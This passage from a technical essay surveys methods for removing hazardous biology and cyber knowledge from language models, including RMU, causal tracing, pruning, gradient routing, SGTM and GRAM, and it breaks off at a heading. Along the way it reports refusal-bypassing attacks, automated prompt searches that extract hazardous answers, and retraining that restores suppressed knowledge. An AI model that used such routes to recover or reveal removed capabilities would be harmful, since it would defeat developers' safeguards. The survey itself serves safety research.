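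Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1 8B, near the end of the model, that adds the word "John" to the prediction. It does so both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when the answer is the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They count this neuron as clean because it contributes one concept, but deleting it to impair knowledge of hacking tools could also impair knowledge of the Bible.

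Hacking and scripture are very different subjects, but they use the same late neuron here because their answers contain the same word. Late units in a language model can therefore follow the vocabulary instead of the subject, as expected in a model with a single output layer. One neuron is not enough to tell how common such sharing is.

Knowledge of facts seems to work in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap report that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed, and that those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact. A fact about a dangerous virus might then depend on neurons for viruses, proteins and a particular organ, all of which ordinary medicine also needs. Only the combination would be specific to the fact. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how a model names the capital of a city's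 state, and found small sets of neurons that carried out single steps. This makes the model easier to understand, but a step such as finding a city's state can serve any question that requires it, much like the clusters in the recurrent networks.

Whether a unit is safe to delete depends on the damage $D_k(U)$ to each skill, not on how easily someone can describe the unit. A neuron with two unrelated meanings would be safe to delete if both were used only for the hazardous capability. Deleting a neuron that represents only "virus" would not be safe, because related skills use that concept too.

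The two theories predict different side effects. Under superposition, the features that share neurons are mostly unrelated, so deletion would do scattered harm to unrelated skills. Cammarata describes neurons that start with one concept and expand to adjacent ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". If that is typical, a hazardous capability shares neurons mostly with related skills, so deletion would harm the skills a developer most wants to keep.

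A larger model might ease this problem. Cammarata trained versions of the improved image network over a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in large ones separate neurons responded to specific cars. A large language model might likewise have neurons for particular pathogens or techniques. Some of these would serve mainly hazardous purposes, but most virology techniques also have benign uses.

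### Related subjects, layer by layer

These maps of language models neither confirm nor refute the prediction from the image networks that related skills share units at every depth. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared broad faculties, and tested the reasoning units only on mathematics and the social units only on questions about beliefs. Leng and Xiong compared tasks that differ in what the model has to do, and Michaud and colleagues looked for one programming language. None of them measured, layer by layer, how much a hazardous subject and related benign subjects depend on the same units.

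To test whether capabilities are laid out by depth, a researcher could rank the neurons in each layer by how much removing them damages hazardous knowledge, remove the top group, and record the losses in expert-level virology, ordinary biology and law. The test answers should be words rather than letters, so that neurons for producing "A" or "B" aren't mistaken for shared knowledge. Removing random groups of the same size would serve as a control, since in Qwen2.5 3B this did as much harm as removing selected ones. Repeating the test on models trained from different starting weights would also help.

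## Can a capability be cut out of a model that is already trained?

The best-known method for unlearning hazardous knowledge is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced alongside the WMDP test. RMU retrains a few layers of a finished language model so that hazardous text produces a useless internal state, without searching for the units that store the knowledge. It edits layers much nearer the input than would be natural if hazardous knowledge had its own units near the output.

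### How RMU works

RMU uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one that training changes. Li and colleagues choose a layer $\ell$ and a random direction $u$, which stays the same throughout. They run text from the forget set and the retain set through the model and compare the running state after layer $\ell$ with a target. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be that state for text $x$ in the copy under training, and $h^0_\ell(x)$ the state in the frozen copy. The loss has two terms:

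$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{x\in\text{forget}}\big\|h_\ell(x)-c\,u\big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x\in\text{retain}}\big\|h_\ell(x)-h^0_\ell(x)\big\|^2.$$

The forget term is small when every hazardous passage produces nearly the same state, a vector of length $c$ in the random direction. The retain term is small when ordinary text produces the same state as before, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Li and colleagues train only the MLPs in layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it because they believe the MLPs encode the model's knowledge.

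The direction $u$ has no meaning. An earlier version of the method compared the states that "expert" and "novice" prompts produced, then pushed the model's state in the direction from expert to novice. Li and colleagues later found that it worked because it made the state larger, and that a random direction worked just as well. RMU therefore disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text rather than giving it a beginner's understanding of the subject.

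The researchers tried every layer from the third to the last, and the ones they chose are all in the first quarter of the network.

| Model | Edited layers | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 5–7 of 32 | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 5–7 of 32 | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |
| Yi-34B | 13–15 of 60 | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |

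Editing early layers can work even if the knowledge is stored elsewhere. The edited layers only have to detect a topic such as virology and add a large meaningless vector to the model's internal state. Later layers cannot use the result, even if their weights still hold the knowledge. RMU therefore depends on telling hazardous text from other text, which is probably easier than telling units that store hazardous biology from those that store ordinary biology. Related text can trigger the same disruption, which would explain why virology scores fall sharply.

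Li and colleagues also tested Selective Synaptic Dampening, which matches the hypothesis more closely. It finds parameters that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set and weakens them. On Zephyr-7B it lowered the biology score by 13.5 points, to 50.2%, but it lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, even more, by 17.4 points, to 40.7%. Li and colleagues had to adapt the method from image networks to language models, so a better version might do less harm, but this result doesn't suggest that hazardous biology has a separate set of parameters.

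### Does the best layer show where the knowledge is?

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to Zephyr-7B at each layer from 3 to 31, keeping $c$ at Li and colleagues' value of 6.5. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not from layer 11 onwards. They traced this pattern to the value of $c$ rather than to the model storing hazardous knowledge in its early layers.

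In the early layers, the state on hazardous text was shorter than 6.5, and training stretched it towards the target. In later layers it was already longer, and training hardly changed its length, so the forget term never became small. This may be because layers can only add to the running state. Three layers can easily add one large vector, but to shrink the state they would have to cancel the contributions of all the layers before them.

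Dang and colleagues then made the target's length depend on the state's original length, with the forget term

$$\mathbb E_{x\in\text{forget}}\big\|h_\ell(x)-\beta\,\|h^0_\ell(x)\|\,u\big\|^2.$$

With $\beta=5$, this adaptive version worked at most layers. The table shows how much further it lowered the average WMDP scores than RMU did.

| Edited layer | Original RMU | Further fall, biology | Further fall, cybersecurity |
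|---|---|---|---|
| 3–10 | Effective | 13.1% | 3.6% |
| 11–31 | Ineffective | 15.6% | 9.6% |

The stronger push slightly lowers the MMLU score. At layer 7, the adaptive version scored 23.7% on biology and 55.0% on MMLU, compared with 28.8% and 56.8% for the original.

The apparent boundary after layer 10 therefore came from a fixed number in the loss. If an edit at almost any depth can lower the WMDP score, success at one layer is not evidence that the model stores the knowledge there. This also applies to late layers, so these experiments neither support nor refute late separation.

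*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compares RMU at layers 11, 22 and 33 and makes a different recommendation, favouring layer 22 because edits at layer 33 made unlearning notably unstable. It tested $c$ values of 0, 1 and 5, so the deep edits may have failed for the reason Dang and colleagues give. The paper also used gradients to estimate RMU's effects on the forget and retain data. These effects were quite similar in size and followed a similar course, which suggests that the edits were not very selective.

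The choice of layer can still matter in practice. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects a model's activations as it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Its developers choose the layer by trial for each new model, and found that the choice mattered more for WMDP than for TOFU, a test of forgetting invented facts. They attribute the difference to the higher-level reasoning that WMDP requires.

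### Locating a fact and changing it

RMU's layers were chosen based on results, but a developer might hope to do better by first finding where the model stores a piece of knowledge. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer language model, could complete correctly.

They located each fact by causal tracing. The model reads a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers then add random noise to the input for "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. They run the noisy sentence again, but restore the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry. Hase and colleagues express the recovery as a fraction of the original loss,

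$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{intact}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

If restoring one group of layers brought the probability back to 0.4, the effect would be $(0.4-0.001)/(0.923-0.001)=0.43$.

Next, they used an editing method called ROME to change one MLP weight matrix so that the model would give a chosen false answer. They repeated the edit at several layers and compared its success with the tracing effect at the same layer. At layer 6, ROME's usual setting, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well when the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

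These percentages partly reflect ROME's high success rate, which averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. This left little variation for tracing to predict, and the failures at the last layer probably account for much of the variance that the choice of layer explains. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection with other editing methods, models and datasets. Many facts also seemed to be stored outside the layers that successful methods edit, for example in layers 16 to 20.

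This is less surprising given the running state, because a layer that adds a strong enough signal for "Paris" can override "Seattle" even if another layer supplied "Seattle". The original fact may still be in the model, since the edit only has to outweigh it in the output.

Unlearning has a different aim, to remove an answer without supplying another. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants of the editing task, including erasing a fact. Tracing was most informative in a variant designed to resemble it, where the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy sentence. Even there, the choice of layer predicted success far better than tracing did.

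Causal tracing locates knowledge only coarsely, by layer. Researchers can instead use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal state as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. Each feature corresponds to a direction in that state, so the method does not require hazardous knowledge to have its own neurons.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes an earlier attempt by Farrell and colleagues to unlearn biology in this way. They looked for features often active on the hazardous biology texts but rarely on the benign ones, and forced them to a negative value whenever they became active. RMU appeared to work better. *Don't Forget It!* reports that a modified version of the procedure kept more safe knowledge than either RMU or the original procedure. Of these methods, this approach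 is the closest to the hypothesis, because it looks for parts that serve hazardous biology and not ordinary biology. But a feature that is inactive on a sample of benign papers may still be needed for questions those papers don't cover.

### Removing 24 skills, one at a time

In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) used training to find the smallest useful edit, instead of locating a skill and then damaging it. They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-1B and tried to remove each of 24 skills separately.

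SCALPEL keeps every original weight matrix $W$ and adds a correction,

$$W'=W+\frac{a}{r}BA,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, $r$ is the rank of the correction and $a$ is a fixed scale. With $r=2$, the correction can respond to only two directions in the matrix's input. A full change to a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns would involve about 4.2 million numbers, whereas this one needs 8,192. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ to narrow the gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers. It also penalises large corrections, and any effect of the corrections on ordinary text.

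The next table gives some of the results. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token of ordinary text, so lower is better. The last column is the model's average score across all 24 skills.

| Skill targeted | Accuracy on that skill | Perplexity | Average over 24 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.1 | 49.7% |
| Mathematical computation | 100% → 0% | 11.1 | 51.6% |
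| Moral reasoning | 94.4% → 19.4% | 11.2 | 48.0% |
| World knowledge | 76.3% → 65.8% | 12.4 | 45.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1% → 24.1% | 17.2 | 42.6% |
| Dialogue | 82.5% → 0% | 13.6 | 41.3% |
| Language generation | 100% → 77.8% | 50.6 | 41.5% |

Narrow skills such as mathematics could be removed with little damage to other skills, while edits aimed at dialogue or language generation did much more damage. Fu and colleagues say that broad generative skills are harder to isolate because they depend on shared circuitry. The results were less encouraging for world knowledge, the category closest to what WMDP measures, than for mathematics. The edit lowered the world knowledge score by only 10.5 points and the average by 4.3.

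The largest drops in accuracy may not mean that the skill was removed. Fu and colleagues define accuracy on the targeted skill as how often the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so a model that had lost all knowledge of arithmetic would score about 50%. A score of 0% means that the model always favours the wrong answer, which requires some ability to tell the two apart. When they targeted mathematics, the average over 24 skills, including mathematics, also rose. Some of the skill may have survived, although gains in other skills could also explain the rise.

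Each targeted skill is tested with only 20 to 40 questions, so a change of a few points may be due to one question. As with MMLU, the average can also hide a serious loss. Fu and colleagues report an average loss of 2.5 points, which a 60-point fall in one skill alone would produce.

The SCALPEL paper also compares its method with eight ways of locating important components, adding noise to the ten components that each one ranked highest. On a task that involves working out who received an object in a sentence, adding noise to the components picked by causal tracing cut accuracy by 38 points, but it also cut the average over all skills from 50% to 4%. SCALPEL cut accuracy on the task by 43 points and left the average at 49%. Adding noise is a crude edit and several of the methods were meant only for analysis, so the comparison doesn't show that they found the wrong components. But it suggests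 that a developer should optimise for preserving other skills during the edit and not rely on a ranking made beforehand.

The size of the correction in each layer roughly shows how deep in the model training interfered with each skill. Corrections for basic language skills were largest in early to middle layers, those for complex reasoning in middle to late layers, and those for creative tasks later still. Edits for word forms, such as verb agreement, peaked earliest. Image networks similarly progress from simple features to complex ones. But Hase and colleagues' results suggest that a skill is not necessarily stored in the layers where interference was easiest to learn.

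Fu and colleagues also found that skills in the same category tended to need similar corrections. This agrees only roughly with the prediction that related tasks share parameters, because different pairs of matrices $A$ and $B$ can produce the same correction.

### Harmful answers and the knowledge behind them

A much smaller edit can stop a model from giving harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this by switching off about 0.0005–0.001% of a model's parameters, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters.

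One method applies gradient attribution to individual weights instead of whole units, estimating how much the loss on harmful answers would rise without each weight. It selects the weights that most support harmful answers, excludes any that are also important for ordinary requests, and sets the remaining selected weights to zero.

The main tests ran several attacks that bypass refusal on one Llama model and two Qwen models. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how willingly and specifically it helped with a harmful request. Before pruning, the Llama model scored 0.79 with its refusals disabled. Pruning cut that score by 82% with a loss of at most five points of accuracy on trivia questions, and by 97% with a loss of up to ten points. Switching off random weights of similar size in the same parts of the network had almost no effect.

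The same weights contributed to many kinds of harmful output. When Orgad and colleagues selected weights using only requests for malware, pruning them also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The weights for different harms overlapped substantially, but had almost no overlap with those for trivia questions.

This result supports the hypothesis only for the production of harmful answers, not for the knowledge in them. The pruned models could still recognise a harmful request and explain why it was dangerous. When Orgad and colleagues used the same method to prune factual recall, the trade-off was much worse. The ability to produce harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to accuracy on trivia questions. They conclude that their method can't separate factual knowledge as it separates harmful answering.

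That control is important because WMDP mostly tests facts. It is not decisive, since trivia spans many subjects and a narrow field of virology might be easier to isolate. But the success with harmful answers doesn't show that hazardous knowledge can be removed, because a model can stop writing malware and still retain the knowledge of how malware works.

Even this separation was imperfect. Orgad and colleagues asked the models harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to requests that models learn to refuse. The Llama model's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The two Qwen models usually still answered, but one now apologised first in 73.0% of answers and the other in 45.9%. Standard benchmarks had shown little general damage and did not detect this large change in behaviour on a subject close to the target.

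The separation seems to come from safety training. Under one attack, with the same limit on lost trivia accuracy, the same method cut harmful answers by only 47.5% in the Llama model before that training, compared with 92.2% afterwards. OLMo's developers released versions from several stages of training. With refusals disabled and a ten-point limit, pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5% in the version that had learned from example answers, and by 94.1% in the version that had also learned to prefer better answers to worse ones. The versions also differ in total training, so this isn't a controlled experiment.

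Safety training rewards a model for treating harmful and harmless answers differently, which ordinary pretraining does little to encourage. In Shi and colleagues' arithmetic networks and Michaud and colleagues' artificial task, skills also separated well only after a deliberate change to training. Model size also helped. In the Qwen family, Orgad and colleagues could separate harmful answering from general ability at 14 and 32 billion parameters, but not at 1.5 billion.

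Layer depth was again a poor predictor of which weights to remove. Refusal depended on a few consecutive layers, but producing harmful answers depended on weights spread more widely across the network, so deleting a block of late layers would miss much of what the method pruned.

### Suppression and removal

The speed of recovery can show whether an edit has suppressed a capability or removed it. Suppose an edited model needs $N_{\text{edited}}$ training steps to regain its old score, and a comparable model that never had the capability needs $N_{\text{new}}$ steps to reach it. The ratio

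$$\rho=\frac{N_{\text{edited}}}{N_{\text{new}}}$$

is near 0 for suppression and near 1 for removal. If the edited model recovers in 100 steps and the other needs 10,000, $\rho$ is 0.01 and the edit removed very little.

Modest further training undoes most edits to trained models. It restores what RMU suppressed, and it largely restored harmful answers in Orgad and colleagues' pruned models. In some cases, though, the retrained models gave responses that had the form of a harmful answer but no useful content. So pruning may have done some lasting damage, but most of the underlying knowledge survived.

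An edited model's resistance to other attacks can be misleading. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers to WMDP questions from the internal states of models treated with RMU, but the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract hazardous answers from Yi-34B. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps against the unedited model but failed after 2,500 steps against the edited one.

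Dang and colleagues explain how the search could fail even if the knowledge is still in the model. The search estimates how small changes to the prompt would affect the output. After RMU, every hazardous prompt leads to almost the same internal state, so the estimates are close to zero and can't guide the search. The classifiers may fail for a similar reason, since later layers can't produce an answer from a meaningless input even if their weights still hold the facts. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, because it changes only three layers.

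*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* reports that redirecting Zephyr-7B's internal state at run time lowered its WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47%, slightly below the score after RMU, while its MMLU score fell by less than one point. The method changes no weights, so all the knowledge is still in the model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the redirection.

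Suppression can still be useful to a developer who keeps the weights private. Li and colleagues designed RMU for this case, so that the developer can apply it after any further training and just before giving users access. RMU offers much less protection once the weights are public, because anyone can then train the model further.

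## Can a capability be confined to chosen units during pretraining?

Editing a finished model leaves most of the hazardous knowledge in place, because training didn't keep that knowledge separate from the rest. A developer can instead choose units to hold the hazardous knowledge before pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Only those units learn from hazardous text, and the developer deletes them at the end. The developer doesn't have to search for the right units, but the method works only if the knowledge stays inside the chosen ones.

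### Routing the gradients

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the basic technique. In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes with a mask that depends on the example. Let $h$ be a layer's activity and $m$ a list of ones and zeros, one for each unit. During training the layer passes on

$$\tilde h=m\odot h+(1-m)\odot \mathrm{sg}(h),$$

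where $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit, and $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) keeps the value of $h$ but treats it as a constant when backpropagation computes gradients. The two parts add up to $h$, so the model's prediction doesn't change. The gradient flows back only through units whose mask is 1, so the example teaches nothing to the weights that feed the others.

Cloud and colleagues ran an early test on closely related tasks, reconstructing different handwritten digits. Their autoencoder compressed each image to 32 values, and they routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 values and 5–9 to the last 16. They then trained a new decoder to rebuild all ten digits from the last 16 values alone. Its average error was 0.08 on 5–9 and 0.32 on 0–4, for which it produced almost the same image every time.

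Withholding data alone would not have separated the two groups of digits. An ordinary autoencoder trained only on the digits 5–9 encoded 0–4 just as well, with an error of 0.08 on both groups. Routing also failed to separate them unless training penalised the size of the 32 numbers. The penalty may account for much of the separation, since an autoencoder trained on 5–9 with a penalty but no routing had an error of 0.11 on those digits and 0.27 on 0–4.

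Cloud and colleagues next divided the 100 classes of a photograph collection into two halves by label number. This split resembles the random one on which Dobs and colleagues measured a segregation index of 0.01. Routing separated the two halves, so training can evidently force similar tasks into different units, but accuracy fell significantly.

Cloud and colleagues also tried the method on virology, in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight of its 20 layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on papers from the WMDP biology forget set and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion harmed general ability more than virology. They then retrained the model for 32 steps on web text, followed by up to 20 steps on two of the forget-set papers. After this retraining,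 the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the forget-set papers, but only 0.03 above it on web text. Retraining on two papers is a weak attempt to restore the capability, so this is weak evidence that the removal lasts.

### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves some attention heads and MLP units in every layer for the hazardous subject. A classifier sorts the training text into a forget set, a retain set and an unlabelled remainder, and a different training rule applies to each.

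| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | What learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | Whole model runs | Gradients of all other parameters set to zero | Reserved parameters only |
| Retain | Reserved parameters set to zero | Normal | All other parameters |
| Unlabelled | Whole model runs | Normal | Everything |

Under the first rule, the rest of the model doesn't learn from hazardous text. The second trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved parameters, so that deleting them does less damage. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

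SGTM also blocks gradients at a different point. Suppose an MLP computes $h=\phi(W_1x)$ and adds $W_2h$ to the running state, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient for the second matrix is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2}=g\,h^{\top}.$$

A mask on the activity $h$ stops the gradient before it reaches $W_1$, but the hazardous text still updates $W_2$, whose gradient depends only on $g$ and the value of $h$. The mask also blocks gradients from passing through $h$ to earlier layers, which disturbs the training of the reserved units there. SGTM avoids both problems by computing all gradients normally and discarding the unwanted ones just before the update.

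### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In their main test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each of the model's 16 layers, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology. They treated a random 10% of the other articles as the retain set and left the rest unlabelled.

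SGTM was compared with two data filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. Neither can remove all the biology, because an article about a naturalist's life may contain some and still be classified as biography.

A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so Shilov and colleagues converted losses into training compute. They trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted the curve $\ell=\alpha C^{-\beta}$, where $C$ is the compute used and $\ell$ the resulting loss. A model with loss $\ell$ therefore performs like an ordinary one trained with $C=(\alpha/\ell)^{1/\beta}$. If the full training run used $C_0$, the compute penalty is

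$$1-\frac{C}{C_0}.$$

On biology, SGTM's penalty was 99%, so the model predicted biology articles about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute. The penalties for the two filters were 95% and 96%. On general knowledge (culture, geography and history), SGTM's penalty was small, and the paper gives it as 5% in some places and 6% in others. Filtering improved general knowledge by the equivalent of 10% to 15% more compute, because the filtered models were trained on fewer subjects with the same training budget.

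SGTM therefore removed slightly more biology than filtering did, and general knowledge declined as a result. This is a good result for removing a whole field of knowledge, but general knowledge such as history and geography has little in common with biology. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are closer to biology, SGTM did worse than the weak filter and better than the strict one.

The model may also have had little biology to lose, because the reserved units had learned the subject poorly with these settings. Its compute penalty on biology was already 85% before the deletion. Shilov and colleagues tried a looser version with 256 reserved MLP units per layer, in which biology text could also train the word embeddings and the second matrix of each MLP. The penalty on biology then rose from 30% before deletion to 88% after. The looser version is better evidence that a network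 can learn a capability and then lose it when the reserved units are deleted, but it removed less than filtering did. The strict version comes closer to preventing the capability from forming, which is enough for a developer who only wants the safe model.

All of these figures come from losses, because models this small can't give meaningful results on the WMDP benchmark. Shilov and colleagues found that the loss had risen across biology tokens generally, not just on a few very badly predicted ones that could have raised the average by themselves.

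### How fast biology comes back

To test whether SGTM had only suppressed biology knowledge, Shilov and colleagues trained each model further on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. They counted the training steps until each model's biology loss matched that of a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
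| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

The strictly filtered model is a reasonable stand-in for one that never learned biology, so the recovery ratio $\rho$ is 50/350, or 0.14, for RMU and 1 for SGTM. By this test, SGTM removed biology about as thoroughly as leaving the articles out of training would have. To restore it, an attacker would need about two thirds as much biology text as the training set contained.

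A model might relearn slowly because it is weaker in general. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models when their general knowledge matched SGTM's, then repeated the attack. SGTM took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model. But SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first, which they take as a sign that it had lost some of the knowledge only superficially.

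Neither SGTM nor filtering is likely to stop a user who puts the hazardous information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues therefore recommend SGTM as one of several layers of defence.

### Absorption

If a developer could label every hazardous passage, filtering would be simpler than routing. Cloud and colleagues compared the two methods on children's stories, using stories that mentioned trees or forests as the forget set. When the labels were complete, filtering made relearning hardest. When some of the tree stories were unlabelled, routing removed more than filtering did, but it also did more damage to the model's performance on other stories. They attribute the stronger removal to an effect they call absorption, in which the reserved units also learn from related text that nobody labelled.

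A simple case shows how this could work. Suppose the right output is 1, the reserved units contribute $f$, the other units contribute $r$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-f-r)^2$. The other units learn in proportion to the remaining error, $1-f-r$. If training on labelled stories has already raised $f$ to 0.9, and $r$ is still 0, the remaining error on an unlabelled story is 0.1, compared with 1 without the reserved units. The other units therefore learn about trees a tenth as fast, and deleting the reserved units brings most of the error back.

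Confining a capability to reserved units works only if those units also run on unlabelled text. DEMix, an older design, has a separate expert for each subject and runs only one at a time. The tree expert didn't run on unlabelled tree stories, so the ordinary expert learned from them instead. Deleting the tree expert therefore removed none of the capability unless every tree story was labelled.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring how much each kind of text would change each group of parameters, relative to the parameters' size. They used a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. Even without masks, Spanish stories mainly changed the reserved parameters. The other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size alone does not explain why so little Spanish ended up in them.

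Absorption can also capture related skills that a developer wants to keep. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one number in the running state. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento. Absorbing Sacramento helps a developer who wants to remove everything about California, but that developer may want to keep Oregon. Ordinary virology could similarly be absorbed along with weapons knowledge. SGTM's rule for retain text should counteract this, because the rest of the model has to learn those texts without help from the reserved units. For that to work, the labels would have to identify benign virology reliably.

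### How much leaks out

Some knowledge from unlabelled text still reaches the other parameters. Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage in the two-language model, which had 64 million parameters. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, which came to 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is

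$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0067,$$

or about 0.7%. With filtering it would be 100%, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled.

Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. If that continues, labelling mistakes would matter less in large models, but even 64 million parameters is tiny by current standards. Spanish is also an unusually easy target, because most of its words never occur in English stories. Hazardous and ordinary virology share a vocabulary, so it may be harder to confine only the hazardous part to the reserved units, and nobody has measured leakage for a pair like that.

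### One module for each subject

A hospital and a member of the public may need different versions of the same model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, so that one training run can produce all of those versions. Every layer has a large core MLP and a small extra MLP, or module, for each restricted subject. The layer's MLP output is

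$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if a part is switched on and 0 if not. The core is always on. To withhold virology, the developer sets the virology module's $m_i$ to 0 in every layer.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both run. Training always updates the module, but updates the core with a probability the developer chooses. When the model trains on general text, training updates the core and sometimes also runs and updates a randomly chosen module, so that the core works well whether modules are on or off.

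The probability that the core learns from restricted text sets how strictly GRAM isolates a subject. Roland and colleagues varied it in a model trained on children's stories and measured performance by the compute ratio. Let $L(s)$ be the loss of an ordinary model after $s$ training steps. A model with loss $\ell$ then has the ratio

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})},$$

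where $\ell_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the ordinary model's final loss. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model does as well as the ordinary one did after 60% of its training.

| Chance that the core learns from restricted text | Core topics | Restricted topic, module on | Restricted topics, modules off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

Letting the core learn from everything improved all the skills, including those meant to be missing, as Caruana's account of eavesdropping between tasks would suggest.

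For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, computer code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core MLP. The core learned from restricted text half the time.

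GRAM's results were close to those of filtering, both on general text and on the subjects kept or removed. GRAM produced five versions of the model from one training run, whereas filtering needed five runs. Roland and colleagues then tried to restore each missing subject by further training on about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. An unlearning method applied after training, which makes the model as uncertain as possible on restricted text, lost most of its effect.

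Roland and colleagues also tried a simpler method in this test. They trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each subject, made of thin matrices like SCALPEL's corrections. With complete labels, the add-ons matched GRAM, so routing gradients during pretraining brought no clear advantage there. But GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together. Its modules worked as well in combination as alone, even though training had never switched them all on at once, while the add-ons generally interfered with one another. Because each of its four modules can be on or off, one GRAM model has $2^4=16$ versions.

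### Missing labels

GRAM's other advantage over the add-ons appeared when Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels in a test on a 400-million-parameter model with smaller modules. GRAM ran and trained the core and all the modules on unlabelled text, which allows absorption. Filtering and the add-ons had to treat unlabelled text as general text.

With every module off, GRAM's compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the add-ons. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, slightly below the 0.99 for filtering. These results agree with those from the tree stories and the Spanish stories, so three experiments now support routing when labels are incomplete.

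At a ratio of 0.60, the model is still far from having lost the subject. Some of the remaining skill is unavoidable, because general text teaches the grammar and much of the science in a virology paper. In the children's stories, even filtering with complete labels left a ratio of 0.78 on the missing topics. The loss on whole papers doesn't measure how much of the remaining skill is dangerous.

The 0.60 ratio also can't be compared with SGTM's 99% penalty, which would correspond to a ratio of 0.01, because Shilov and colleagues fitted their curve across models of different sizes, while Roland and colleagues followed a single model size through training. The two studies also used different texts.

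### Larger models

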